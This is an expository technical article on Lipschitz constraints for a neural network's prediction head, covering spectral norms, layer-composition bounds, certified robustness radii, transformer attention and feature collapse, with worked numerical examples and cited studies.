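# Lipschitz constraints on a neural network's prediction head: what they guarantee, how they are enforced and what they cost in accuracy

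## Features, heads and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constraint on a prediction head limits how much the last stage of a neural network can amplify a change in its input. The earlier stages turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers, and the head turns that list into the scores that determine the answer. If tampering or camera noise changes the list slightly, the scores change too, and the constraint caps the ratio of the change in the scores to the change in the list. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor at Bonn. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he wrote down a slightly more general form of this bound in 1864 while studying Fourier series.

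### From features to an answer

The feature map, or backbone, is the part of the network that turns an input x into a feature vector h = Φ(x), and the head is everything after it. The simplest head is a single linear layer, Wh + b, where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b is a vector with one constant per class. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the standard feedforward network this way, as a stack of hidden layers followed by a final linear layer.

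The head computes a number called a logit for each class. It multiplies the class's row of weights with h entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the class's constant. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax usually converts them to positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and choosing it is called argmax. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the predicted class. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest.

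For example, a head with two features, three classes and b = 0 might have the class vectors (the rows of W) (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3). Each has length 2, and they point 120 degrees apart. At h = (1, 0) the logits are 2, −1 and −1, so the first class wins with a margin of 3, and softmax gives it a probability of about 0.91. Rotating h by 60 degrees, to (1/2, √3/2), changes the logits to 1, 1 and −2. The first two classes then tie, and the slightest further rotation in either direction determines which one wins.

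The Lipschitz constant of a "classifier" always means the constant of its logits, because the predicted class can change at a tie while h barely moves, which leaves the ratio of the two changes without a finite bound. Brau and colleagues make the general point that every Lipschitz function is continuous, so a classifier that predicts more than one class cannot be Lipschitz. The logits do vary continuously, and the margin measures how far they are from a tie.

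### What disturbs the features

Whatever happens to x reaches the head only as a change in h. The causes differ a good deal:

- An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has searched for because it makes the network fail. It can be too small to see.
- Sensor noise is the random error of a camera or microphone.
- Corruption is cruder damage to the input, such as blur, fog or heavy compression.
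- Data shift means that the inputs themselves have become different in kind from the training data: a new hospital with a new scanner, say.

In their systematic review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) name the first and last of these as major concerns for reliable models, and tie both to how sensitive a network is to its input. A Lipschitz limit on the head holds whatever caused the change in h, but it does not restrict the size or direction of that change.

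An early experiment shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest changes that would make a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image, and an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. Good performance under noise is therefore weak evidence that a network resists attacks. A Lipschitz constant concerns the worst direction, so it suits the study of attacks but can seem too pessimistic about noise.

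### The Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖.

The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length (other measures of length give other constants). The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f). For a smooth function of one variable, it is the steepest slope anywhere on the graph. The ReLU, the most familiar nonlinear function used between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has constant 1/2, correcting the value of 1 given in some earlier work. A change in the logits therefore changes the softmax output by at most half as much.

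For a linear head the constant takes one line to find. Subtract the outputs at two feature vectors h and h′, and b cancels:

(Wh + b) − (Wh′ + b) = W(h − h′).

The change in the head's output depends only on the difference δ = h − h′, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest value that ‖Wδ‖/‖δ‖ can take. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) defines the spectral norm of a matrix as this same maximum, so the head's Lipschitz constant equals the spectral norm of W.

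A matrix's spectral norm is also its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.

For the three-class head, let δ = (p, q). The three logits change by 2p, −p + √3q and −p − √3q, and the squares of these changes add up to 6p² + 6q². Hence ‖Wδ‖ = √6 · ‖δ‖, and the spectral norm is √6, about 2.45. Both singular values are √6 because the head's three weight vectors are evenly spaced and equally long, so it stretches every direction equally, whereas most heads stretch some directions more than others.

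People often confuse the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights during training, shrinks the Frobenius norm. The squared Frobenius norm also equals the sum of the squared singular values, whereas the spectral norm is the largest singular value alone. In the three-class head the squared weights add up to 12, so the Frobenius norm is √12, about 3.46. A head with class vectors (√6, 0), (−√6, 0) and (0, 0) has the same Frobenius norm and therefore the same weight decay penalty. But it stretches features in only one direction, so its spectral norm is √12 instead of √6, and in the worst case it amplifies a change in the features 1.41 times as much.

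Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay shrinks a matrix in all directions, so the network may lose information it needs about its input. A penalty on the spectral norm, by contrast, shrinks the matrix only in the direction it stretches most.

### Composing layers

Let g act first and f second. Then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(f) · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g) · ‖x − x′‖,

and so Lip(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g). This is the composition rule. With the head as f and the feature map as g, it gives the whole network a constant of at most the spectral norm of W times Lip(Φ). The rule applies again inside Φ, layer by layer. If every nonlinearity has constant 1, as ReLU has, the network's constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of all its linear layers.

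Szegedy and colleagues did this calculation in the same work in which they described adversarial examples. They used AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the last of which is the head. Their bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product of all eight is about 793,000, and the head contributes only a factor of 4. They wrote that large upper bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, while small ones (relative to the margins between the logits) rule them out. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and others took up the idea. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) used the same kind of product as its bound for proving that a classifier's predictions are stable.

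The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far above the network's true constant. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal changes tenfold and leaves vertical ones unchanged, and the next does the reverse. Each has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they stretch every change by exactly 10. For the product to be exact, the direction that each layer stretches most must arrive as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, argue that in practice these directions tend to misalign. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, they show that the product is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or about 100 in total for a network with five linear layers.

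They also measured the overshoot on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search over the whole input space approximates the true constant very closely.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

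The spectral product is five times too large at four layers and more than a thousand times too large at ten. Grid search is impractical for networks with many inputs, and Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. The best-known methods for finding tighter bounds solve a large optimisation problem called a semidefinite program, but Syed and Hu report that this approach scales poorly to large networks. They call the spectral product, though loose, arguably the most popular bound in practice.

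The upper bound becomes much looser for a modern image network. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the constant of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, after training it on the ImageNet photo collection. The product of the layers' constants gave an upper bound about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, which was the steepest slope at any of 200,000 sampled images. They think the true constant is near the lower bound, and they checked this on a toy problem with two inputs and three classes. There, the training points gave a lower bound of 136, the product gave an upper bound of 389, and a dense sample of a million points gave 144. This is decent evidence for small networks but only suggestive for ResNet50, because its input space is too large to sample densely.

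None of this difficulty touches a linear head taken by itself. It is one matrix, and its constant is its largest singular value, exactly.

### Global and local constants

The definition above covers every possible pair of inputs, so the constant it gives is global. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines a local Lipschitz constant as the smallest L that works for all pairs within a chosen region, such as a small ball around one image. The local constant never exceeds the global one and is often far smaller, but it applies only within that region, so another image needs a new calculation.

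Some functions have local Lipschitz constants but no global one. For example, the slope of x² never exceeds 2 between −1 and 1, but it grows without limit further out. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, behave similarly. An attention layer multiplies functions of its input with one another, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Luo and colleagues describe it as locally but not globally Lipschitz. Khromov and Singh could therefore give local estimates but no upper bound for the vision transformer they studied.

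A linear head has the same Lipschitz constant locally and globally. The difference between its outputs, W(h − h′), depends only on the difference between the feature vectors, so the three-class head has constant √6 around every point. A transformer's linear head therefore has an exact global constant, even though the feature map below it may have no finite one.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack alters each input by up to a stated amount. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no alteration up to that amount can change the answer. Here, the proof compares the margin with a Lipschitz constant.

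Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy bracket the share of inputs on which the network is correct and no permitted change can fool it. Attacked accuracy can overestimate this share, since a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked strong until someone tuned the attack. Certified accuracy can underestimate it, because a loose Lipschitz bound leaves many stable answers without a proof. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, because a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate that its answer will not change.

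## What a bound on the head guarantees and what it leaves open

A limit on the head's Lipschitz constant supports one step in an argument that a disturbance cannot change a classifier's answer. In full, the argument is:

1. The head's Lipschitz constant is at most K.
2. The disturbance moves the feature vector by at most d.
3. The logit vector therefore moves by at most K·d.
4. The margin exceeds √2·K·d, the most that such a movement can remove from it, so the predicted class stays the same.

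The √2 appears because the margin is a difference between two logits. For a given distance moved by the logit vector, the margin shrinks most when the top logit falls and the runner-up logit rises by the same amount t. The vector then moves by √2·t and the margin shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. Brau and colleagues divide by the same factor in their certificate for a whole network.

In the three-class head, K is √6 and the margin at h = (1, 0) is 3, so the first class keeps the highest score as long as d is below 3/(√2 · √6), or about 0.87. This is also the distance from h to the nearest ties, which lie along lines through the origin at 60 degrees to h. The bound is exact here because this head stretches every direction equally. For most heads it is smaller than necessary, and comparing the class vectors pair by pair gives a larger safe distance.

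A bound on the head gives only K. The value of d depends on the disturbance and usually on the feature map, and the margin depends on the trained network and the input.

Occasionally, d can be bounded without studying the feature map. Suppose a company stores feature vectors of 512 numbers, rounds each number to the nearest 0.01, and runs the head later. Rounding changes each number by at most 0.005, so d is at most 0.005 · √512, or about 0.11. If K is √6, every stored vector with a margin above 0.4 provably keeps its class. A bound on d is also available when a training method deliberately perturbs the features by a limited amount. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, does this to a hidden layer and states the first three steps as one proposition, that a change of size ε in that layer moves the logits by at most ε times the Lipschitz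 constant of the layers above it.

When the disturbance is a change in the pixels, d depends on the feature map Φ and, by the composition rule, is at most Lip(Φ) times the size of the pixel change. Running an attack and recording how far the features move also gives d for that input, but the head can then be run on the recorded features directly. The bound is therefore useful only for disturbances that nobody has tried.

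A large margin also proves little without the other steps. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In an ordinary network, ResNet-56, the margin starts at 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, so its answer is safe over more than three times that distance, even though its margin, calculated from the radius with their formula, is only about 0.34.

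### Halving the head and doubling the features

Halving W and doubling every feature leaves the logits unchanged for every x, because (W/2)(2Φ(x)) + b = WΦ(x) + b. The network gives the same answers and is vulnerable to the same attacks, even though the head's Lipschitz constant has halved, from 2.45 to 1.22 in the three-class example. Any pixel change now moves the features twice as far, so the product K·d stays the same.

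Training can make this exchange whenever the last layers of Φ use ReLU, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every positive c. For example, doubling the weights and constants of the last hidden layer doubles the features. Training can therefore satisfy a penalty or a cap on W alone without making the network any less sensitive. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) similarly note in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* that a later head can compensate for any overall rescaling of Φ.

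They also saw a similar exchange in an experiment. They trained a network with one hidden layer of eight units on four points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners share a class. After 10,500 rounds of ordinary training, they added a penalty on spectral norms. When the penalty covered both layers, it acted mostly on the head and failed to control the feature layer's norm. When it covered only the feature layer, it controlled that layer's norm, but the head's norm grew. The network is tiny, and its nonlinearity, GELU, follows the ReLU scaling rule only approximately. The comparison also did not include a penalty on the head alone. Still, the growth of the unpenalised head is what we would expect from the exchange.

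Several things can restrain the exchange, to different degrees.

Weight decay on all layers penalizes doubling the feature scale to offset a halved head, but only slightly in a deep network. If ten hidden layers share the doubling, each needs to grow by only about 7%. If all eleven layers, including the head, started with equal Frobenius norms, the sum of squared weights also rises by about 7%.

In transfer learning, people keep a trained feature map Φ and replace its head with one fitted to the new task. If they freeze Φ, a cap on the new head is a real restriction, because the features can't grow to compensate.

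Feature normalisation divides each feature vector by its own length, so h always has length 1 and doubling Φ has no effect on it. But many normalisation layers then multiply each feature by a learned gain, so training can still halve W and double the gain to compensate. Normalisation also fixes only the length of h, and a small change in Φ(x) can still change the direction of h a lot. If Φ(x) has length 0.01, a sideways change of 0.01 turns it by 45 degrees, and the normalised vector moves by 0.77. Normalisation does give d a value of 2, since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, but that value is too large to be useful. With b = 0 the margin can't exceed √2·K, and the argument would need one above 2√2·K.

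A cap on Lip(Φ) completes the proof. If Φ has Lipschitz constant at most 1, a pixel change of size ε moves the features by at most ε and the logits by at most K·ε. Training can still shift scale from the head to the features while Φ is below its cap, but the product of the two caps still bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

Yang and colleagues derive a bound from which these changes of scale drop out. Take a head with b = 0 and an input x in class c. To push x into class k, an attacker must change it by at least

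cos θ · ‖Φ(x)‖ / G,

where θ is the angle between Φ(x) and the difference of the two class vectors, and G is the steepest slope of the feature map within the range of changes under consideration. The numerator is the distance in feature space from Φ(x) to the tie between c and k. Halving W leaves θ alone, so it changes nothing. Doubling Φ doubles both ‖Φ(x)‖ and G, so that changes nothing either. In the three-class head at h = (1, 0) the numerator is 0.87, and if the feature map's slope never exceeds 5 nearby, the input has to move by at least 0.17.

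The length of the features isn't fixed. Yang and colleagues found that both ‖Φ(x)‖ and cos θ grew from their starting values during ordinary training, on the four-point task and on MNIST digits. Longer features help only if G grows more slowly than their length.

### Halving the head alone

Halving W while leaving Φ unchanged makes the network less confident but no harder to fool. At h = (1, 0), the logits of the three-class head change from 2, −1 and −1 to 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the top probability falls from 0.91 to 0.69. At (1/2, √3/2), the first two logits both fall from 1 to 1/2, so they remain tied. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number keeps their order at every h, so no decision boundary moves.

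| Change to the network | Spectral norm of W | Top probability | Margin | Feature distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Halve W, double Φ | 1.22 | 0.91 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Halve W only | 1.22 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

In the middle row, the distance to a tie has doubled, but any pixel change also moves the features twice as far. An attacker needs the same change to the image in all three rows.

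The argument assumes that b = 0 or that b shrinks along with W. Otherwise the boundaries move, though not necessarily in a helpful direction. For example, suppose there are two classes and one feature h, and the logits differ by 2h − 1, so they tie at h = 1/2. Halving the weights but not the biases changes the difference to h − 1 and moves the tie to h = 1. An unperturbed input with h = 0.8 then switches class.

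A constraint can also move boundaries if it changes the shape of W, for example by shrinking its largest singular value without changing the others. Training under a constraint may also lead to a different Φ, because the loss depends on the size of the logits. Either effect might improve or harm robustness, and the bound K·d doesn't determine which.

For a given change in the features, though, a smaller K does tighten the limit on how far the logits, and therefore the probabilities, can move. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so a feature change of size d moves the probability vector by at most K·d/2. If K is √6 and d is 0.1, the limit is 0.12. Near a tie, the movement can come close to this limit. Moving the feature vector (1/2, √3/2) by 0.1 straight across the boundary raises the first class's probability from 0.49 to 0.57 and lowers the second's by the same amount, so the probability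 vector moves by 0.118.

The limit is very loose when the class probabilities are far from tied. With two classes at probabilities p and 1 − p, softmax multiplies a small change in the logits by at most 2p(1 − p). This factor is 1/2 when p = 1/2 and about 0.02 when p = 0.99. In the three-class head, moving h from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) lowers the top probability by only 0.03.

A bound on the head is useful to someone who acts on the probabilities. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a doctor whenever the top probability is below 0.8, and not want small errors in the features to change that decision. Halving the weights W also lowers the top probability, so the hospital would have to choose a new threshold. But someone who cares about the predicted class needs to know how far the features must move to produce a wrong class, which the Lipschitz constant K alone doesn't determine.

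### Bounding the features of a transformer

For a stack of linear layers and ReLUs, the product of spectral norms gives a finite d, though it may be loose. This method gives no finite d for an ordinary transformer because of its attention layers. A transformer represents an input as a list of vectors called tokens, one for each piece of text or patch of an image. In an attention layer, each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights come from a softmax of dot products between them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that such a layer has no global Lipschitz constant under any of the usual measures of length.

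A small example shows why dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The three tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and every learned weight is 1. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so the three attention weights are equal and its output is the plain average. If the first token changes from 0 to t, the attention weights on s and −s become proportional to e^(ts) and e^(−ts), and one of them dominates sooner when s is larger. The slope of the first token's output at t = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100, so no constant bounds it for every s. In the general proof, the variance of the tokens takes the place of s², and Kim and colleagues show that adding constant terms to the layer doesn't make it Lipschitz.

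Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, is sensitive at the opposite extreme, when a token's entries are nearly equal. It subtracts from each token the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. A token with entries (1.001, 0.999) becomes (1, −1), while (0.999, 1.001) becomes (−1, 1), so the layer amplifies the difference between the two a thousandfold. Brau and colleagues note that the gain grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero, but Kim and colleagues state that layer normalisation is Lipschitz and that they have a bound for it. The two claims are compatible if the bound allows for the small constant that most implementations add to the variance before taking the square root. With a typical constant of 0.00001, the gain in this two-entry case cannot exceed about 316, which is finite but still large.

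One response is to change how attention weights are computed. Kim and colleagues use squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. This makes the layer Lipschitz if it uses the same weights for the two sides of each comparison, although the bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N · log N. They tested it on predicting the next character of English text, with a fixed learning rate. The ordinary transformer's best test loss was 1.017, with eight layers, and the distance-based version reached 1.008 with twelve. When they also divided each attention layer by its upper bound, the best loss was 1.029, with sixteen layers. The modified versions did worse mainly in shallow models. With two layers, the loss was 1.061 for the ordinary transformer, 1.168 for the distance-based version and 1.246 for the version that was also divided by its bound.

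*LipsFormer* (2023) describes a different replacement, which compares tokens by the angle between them. It needs only bounded weights and a small smoothing term to be Lipschitz. The network scales each block's output by a small multiplier. If that multiplier is one over the number of blocks, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any block. This bound doesn't grow with depth, but it grows exponentially with κ, from about 2.7 at κ = 1 to about 22,000 at κ = 10.

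The other response is to keep ordinary attention and settle for a local constant, which is finite on any closed and bounded set of inputs, such as images with a fixed range of pixel values. Luo and colleagues collect several formulas for this constant. For 100 tokens, weight matrices of spectral norm 1, and an input whose overall norm stays below 10, a formula they credit to Hu and colleagues (2024) gives a constant of about 2 million for one attention layer. One from Castin and colleagues (2024) gives at most about 3,500. Doubling the permitted norm roughly quadruples both.

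Such a bound proves that d is finite for every change that stays inside the chosen set. If the set is a small ball around one image, a certificate for that image needs nothing more. But the bound can be too large to be useful. If twelve layers each had a constant of 3,500, their product would exceed 10⁴², and no margin would be large enough to compensate. Kim and colleagues also warn that knowing a function is Lipschitz does not help if the constant may be enormous. They add that each layer's inputs lie in a different set, which depends on the weights of the layers before it, so the calculation must be redone for each layer.

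Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they think Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilising training than to certification. So for now, the d that multiplies the head's K is either infinite or too large to use for an ordinary transformer of any depth.

### When features collapse

Features can also vary too little with the input. A feature map that sends every image to the same vector has Lipschitz constant 0, so it satisfies any Lipschitz bound. No attack can change the resulting classifier's prediction, but its accuracy on a balanced three-class test is one third.

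Partial collapse is harder to notice. If Φ maps scans from a new, faulty machine to the same features as normal scans from the old one, the head computes the same logits for both, with the same high confidence. No bound on K can prevent this, because the head receives the same input in both cases.

Ruling this out takes a lower bound as well as an upper one. A function f is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants m and L such that, for every pair of inputs,

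m · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖.

The three-class head satisfies this with m = L = √6. The other head from the earlier comparison, with class vectors (√6, 0), (−√6, 0) and (0, 0), does not, because vertical changes in the features do not change its logits. A Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 does not guarantee the condition either. Luo and colleagues prove that a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 has Lipschitz constant 1 but still sends some differences to zero if it has fewer outputs than inputs. A head with 512 features and ten classes sends at least 502 independent directions to zero, whatever its spectral norm.

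Some of this loss is desirable, because a classifier should ignore differences that are irrelevant to its answer. The lighting in a photograph shouldn't affect whether the answer is "cat", and a network that preserved every difference in its input would pass information about the lighting on to the head. The loss is harmful when the discarded differences are relevant to the classification.

Requiring large margins gives some protection here, and capping the head's Lipschitz constant at K strengthens it. Take two inputs from different classes, both classified correctly, with margins m₁ and m₂ and feature vectors a distance D apart. The difference between the two classes' logits must change by at least m₁ + m₂ from one input to the other, and it can change by at most √2·K·D, so D is at least (m₁ + m₂)/(√2·K). With K = √6 and margins of 3, the features must be at least 1.73 apart. This holds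 only for inputs that the network classifies correctly by those margins. It doesn't prevent two inputs of the same class from mapping to the same features, or an unfamiliar input from mapping to features close to those of familiar ones.

Residual blocks can build a lower bound on distances into the feature map itself. Such a block outputs x + f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, f(x) can never cancel the difference between two inputs, and the block changes every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. The block is also invertible, since starting from the output y and repeating the step x ← y − f(x) recovers the input. Kim and colleagues tried this inversion on attention blocks with random weights. It failed for ordinary dot-product attention but worked for their distance-based version once they had scaled f down far enough.

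The lower bound weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks guarantee only that distances change by a factor between about 0.001 and 58. With c = 0.9, the range is one ten-billionth to 613, which barely excludes collapse.

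## Class margins and the certified radius of a linear head

A classifier's answer depends only on the differences between its logits. The class with the largest logit wins, and adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. For a linear head, the gap between class l and a rival class i is

f_l − f_i = (w_l − w_i) · h + b_l − b_i,

where w_l and w_i are the rows of W for the two classes, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If a disturbance changes h by δ, the gap changes by (w_l − w_i) · δ, which is at most ‖w_l − w_i‖ · ‖δ‖. What matters for a decision is therefore how far apart the class vectors are. The spectral norm of W puts a ceiling on these distances, but the ceiling can be far too high.

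### A certificate from one Lipschitz constant

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the predicted class at a given input. The simplest certificate needs only the margin and a Lipschitz constant L for the whole map from input to logits. As with the head alone, an input change of size ε moves the logit vector by at most L · ε, and so narrows the winner's lead over any rival by at most √2 · L · ε. No class can therefore overtake the winner while ε is below

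margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The √2 is specific to Euclidean length. In Brau and colleagues' general formula, the factor is 2 when length means the largest absolute entry of a vector, since one logit can then fall by the full length of the change while another rises by the same amount. The factor is 1 when length means the sum of the absolute entries, since the changes in the two logits can then total no more than that length.

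### A certificate for each pair of classes

A sharper certificate treats each rival separately. If Φ has Lipschitz constant L_Φ, an input change of size ε moves the features by at most L_Φ · ε, and so changes the gap between l and i by at most L_Φ · ‖w_l − w_i‖ · ε. Class i can't overtake until this reaches the current gap. The certified radius is therefore the minimum, over all rivals i, of

(f_l − f_i) / (L_Φ · ‖w_l − w_i‖).

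This radius is never smaller than the one computed from the spectral norm K of W, with L = K · L_Φ. The vector with 1 in position l, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere has length √2, and the transpose of W maps it to w_l − w_i. Therefore, ‖w_l − w_i‖ is at most √2 · K.

In the three-class head, the class vectors (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3) are all √12, or about 3.46, apart. At h = (1, 0) both gaps are 3, so the pairwise radius in feature space is 3/√12, or about 0.866, the same as the spectral bound found earlier.

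For a linear head, the pairwise radius in feature space is the exact distance to the nearest tie. The feature vectors at which two classes tie form a flat surface (a line when there are two features), and dividing the gap by ‖w_l − w_i‖ gives the distance from a feature vector to that surface. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a certificate for any classifier with smooth logits, using the steepest slope of each gap f_l − f_i near the input. They noted that the certificate is exact for linear classifiers.

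Tsuzuku and colleagues then stated the pairwise formula for a network with a linear head, for any value of L_Φ, and said that it follows directly from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. The main theorem of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* is looser because it bounds each logit separately and adds the two constants. For a linear head, a logit's constant is the length of its class vector, so the three-class head gets a radius of only 3/(2 + 2), or 0.75. Adding the constants assumes that a single disturbance can lower one logit and raise the other as fast as possible. That would require the two class vectors to point in opposite directions, but here they are 120 degrees apart. An appendix proves the tighter version, with one constant for each difference between logits.

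Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, proved the case L_Φ = 1. Earlier networks with Lipschitz constant 1 had kept the class vectors perpendicular and of length 1. Two such vectors are √2 apart, so the pairwise and spectral certificates coincide. The pairwise formula also holds when the class vectors are not perpendicular, so Singla and colleagues dropped that requirement. When they left the head unconstrained, the class vectors often grew long and the certificates shrank, so they fixed each vector's length at 1 and let its direction vary.

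The minimum must be taken over every rival class, because the nearest tie may not be with the runner-up. Suppose a head with b = 0 distinguishes two breeds of dog, with class vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and two makes of car, with class vectors (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). At h = (0.5, 1) the logits are 6, 4, −4 and −6. The runner-up is the other breed, with a gap of 2. Its class vector is 2 away from the winner's, so the tie with it is at distance 1. The gap to the first make of car is 10, but the class vectors are 20 apart, so that tie is only 0.5 away. A radius calculated from the runner-up alone would be 1, twice the correct value.

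### Changes common to all classes

Adding (10, 0) to every class vector in the three-class head makes them (12, 0), (9, √3) and (9, −√3), and raises every logit by 10 times the first feature. At h = (1, 0), the logits change from 2, −1 and −1 to 12, 9 and 9, but the first is still 3 above the other two. The differences between class vectors don't change either. The predicted class and the softmax probabilities stay the same at every h, because adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output.

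The spectral norm, however, rises from 2.45 to √306, or about 17.5. A change in the first feature now moves all three logits far in the same direction. The spectral norm includes this shared movement, even though it cannot affect which class has the largest logit. The spectral certificate therefore shrinks to 3/(√2 · 17.5), or about 0.12, while the nearest tie is still 0.866 away.

| Head and feature vector | Spectral certificate | Separate constant for each logit | Pairwise certificate (exact) |
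|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, h = (1, 0) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same head with (10, 0) added to each class vector | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Dogs and cars, h = (0.5, 1) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Hein and Andriushchenko pointed out that a small Lipschitz constant for every logit implies a good certificate, but the converse does not hold. In the shifted head, for example, each logit has a large Lipschitz constant, yet the decisions are as stable as those of the original head.

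Subtracting the average class vector from every class vector leaves all probabilities unchanged and never raises the spectral norm. In the shifted head the average is (10, 0), so the subtraction undoes the shift and cuts the spectral norm by a factor of seven. A penalty or cap on the spectral norm could have the same effect during training. Someone tracking only the norm would then see a large improvement, even though no input had become harder to misclassify.

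A shift as large as (10, 0) is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class, and its gradients for the class vectors add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves their average where it started, typically close to zero, and weight decay shrinks it further. (Optimisers that scale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, don't preserve the average exactly.)

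But a head whose class vectors average to zero can still get a poor spectral certificate. The vectors for the dogs and cars average to zero, yet the certificate gives a radius of 0.07 when the true distance is 0.5. That head's spectral norm of 20 comes from the first feature, which separates dogs from cars. The margin of 2 is the gap between the two breeds, which the first feature doesn't affect. The spectral certificate divides the smallest gap by the steepest slope, even when they belong to different pairs of classes. This problem seems more likely to matter in practice, since real datasets often contain groups of similar classes.

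### From features to pixels

Suppose Φ has Lipschitz constant 10. Moving the features by 0.866 then requires a pixel change of at least 0.0866, so the three-class head has a certified radius of 0.0866 for an image with Φ(x) = (1, 0). With the shifted head and the spectral certificate, the certified radius would be only 0.012.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0866 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 22 of the usual 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each can change by less than half a step. Singla and colleagues report certified accuracy at several radii, including 36/255, or about 0.141. This image would not count as certified at that radius, which would require a margin of about 4.9.

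The pairwise certificate is exact in feature space but only a lower bound in pixel space, because the direction that Φ stretches most may not affect the gap between the two classes' scores. Suppose Φ multiplies the first feature by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. For the two breeds of dog, L_Φ · ‖w_l − w_i‖ is 10 · 2 = 20, but the gap depends only on the second feature, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2 and the certificate is ten times too small.

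One remedy is to bound the Lipschitz constant of each logit difference across the whole network, instead of bounding the head separately. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) do this in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. Their method accounts for how successive layers interact, and they prove that its bound is never looser than the product of the layers' constants.

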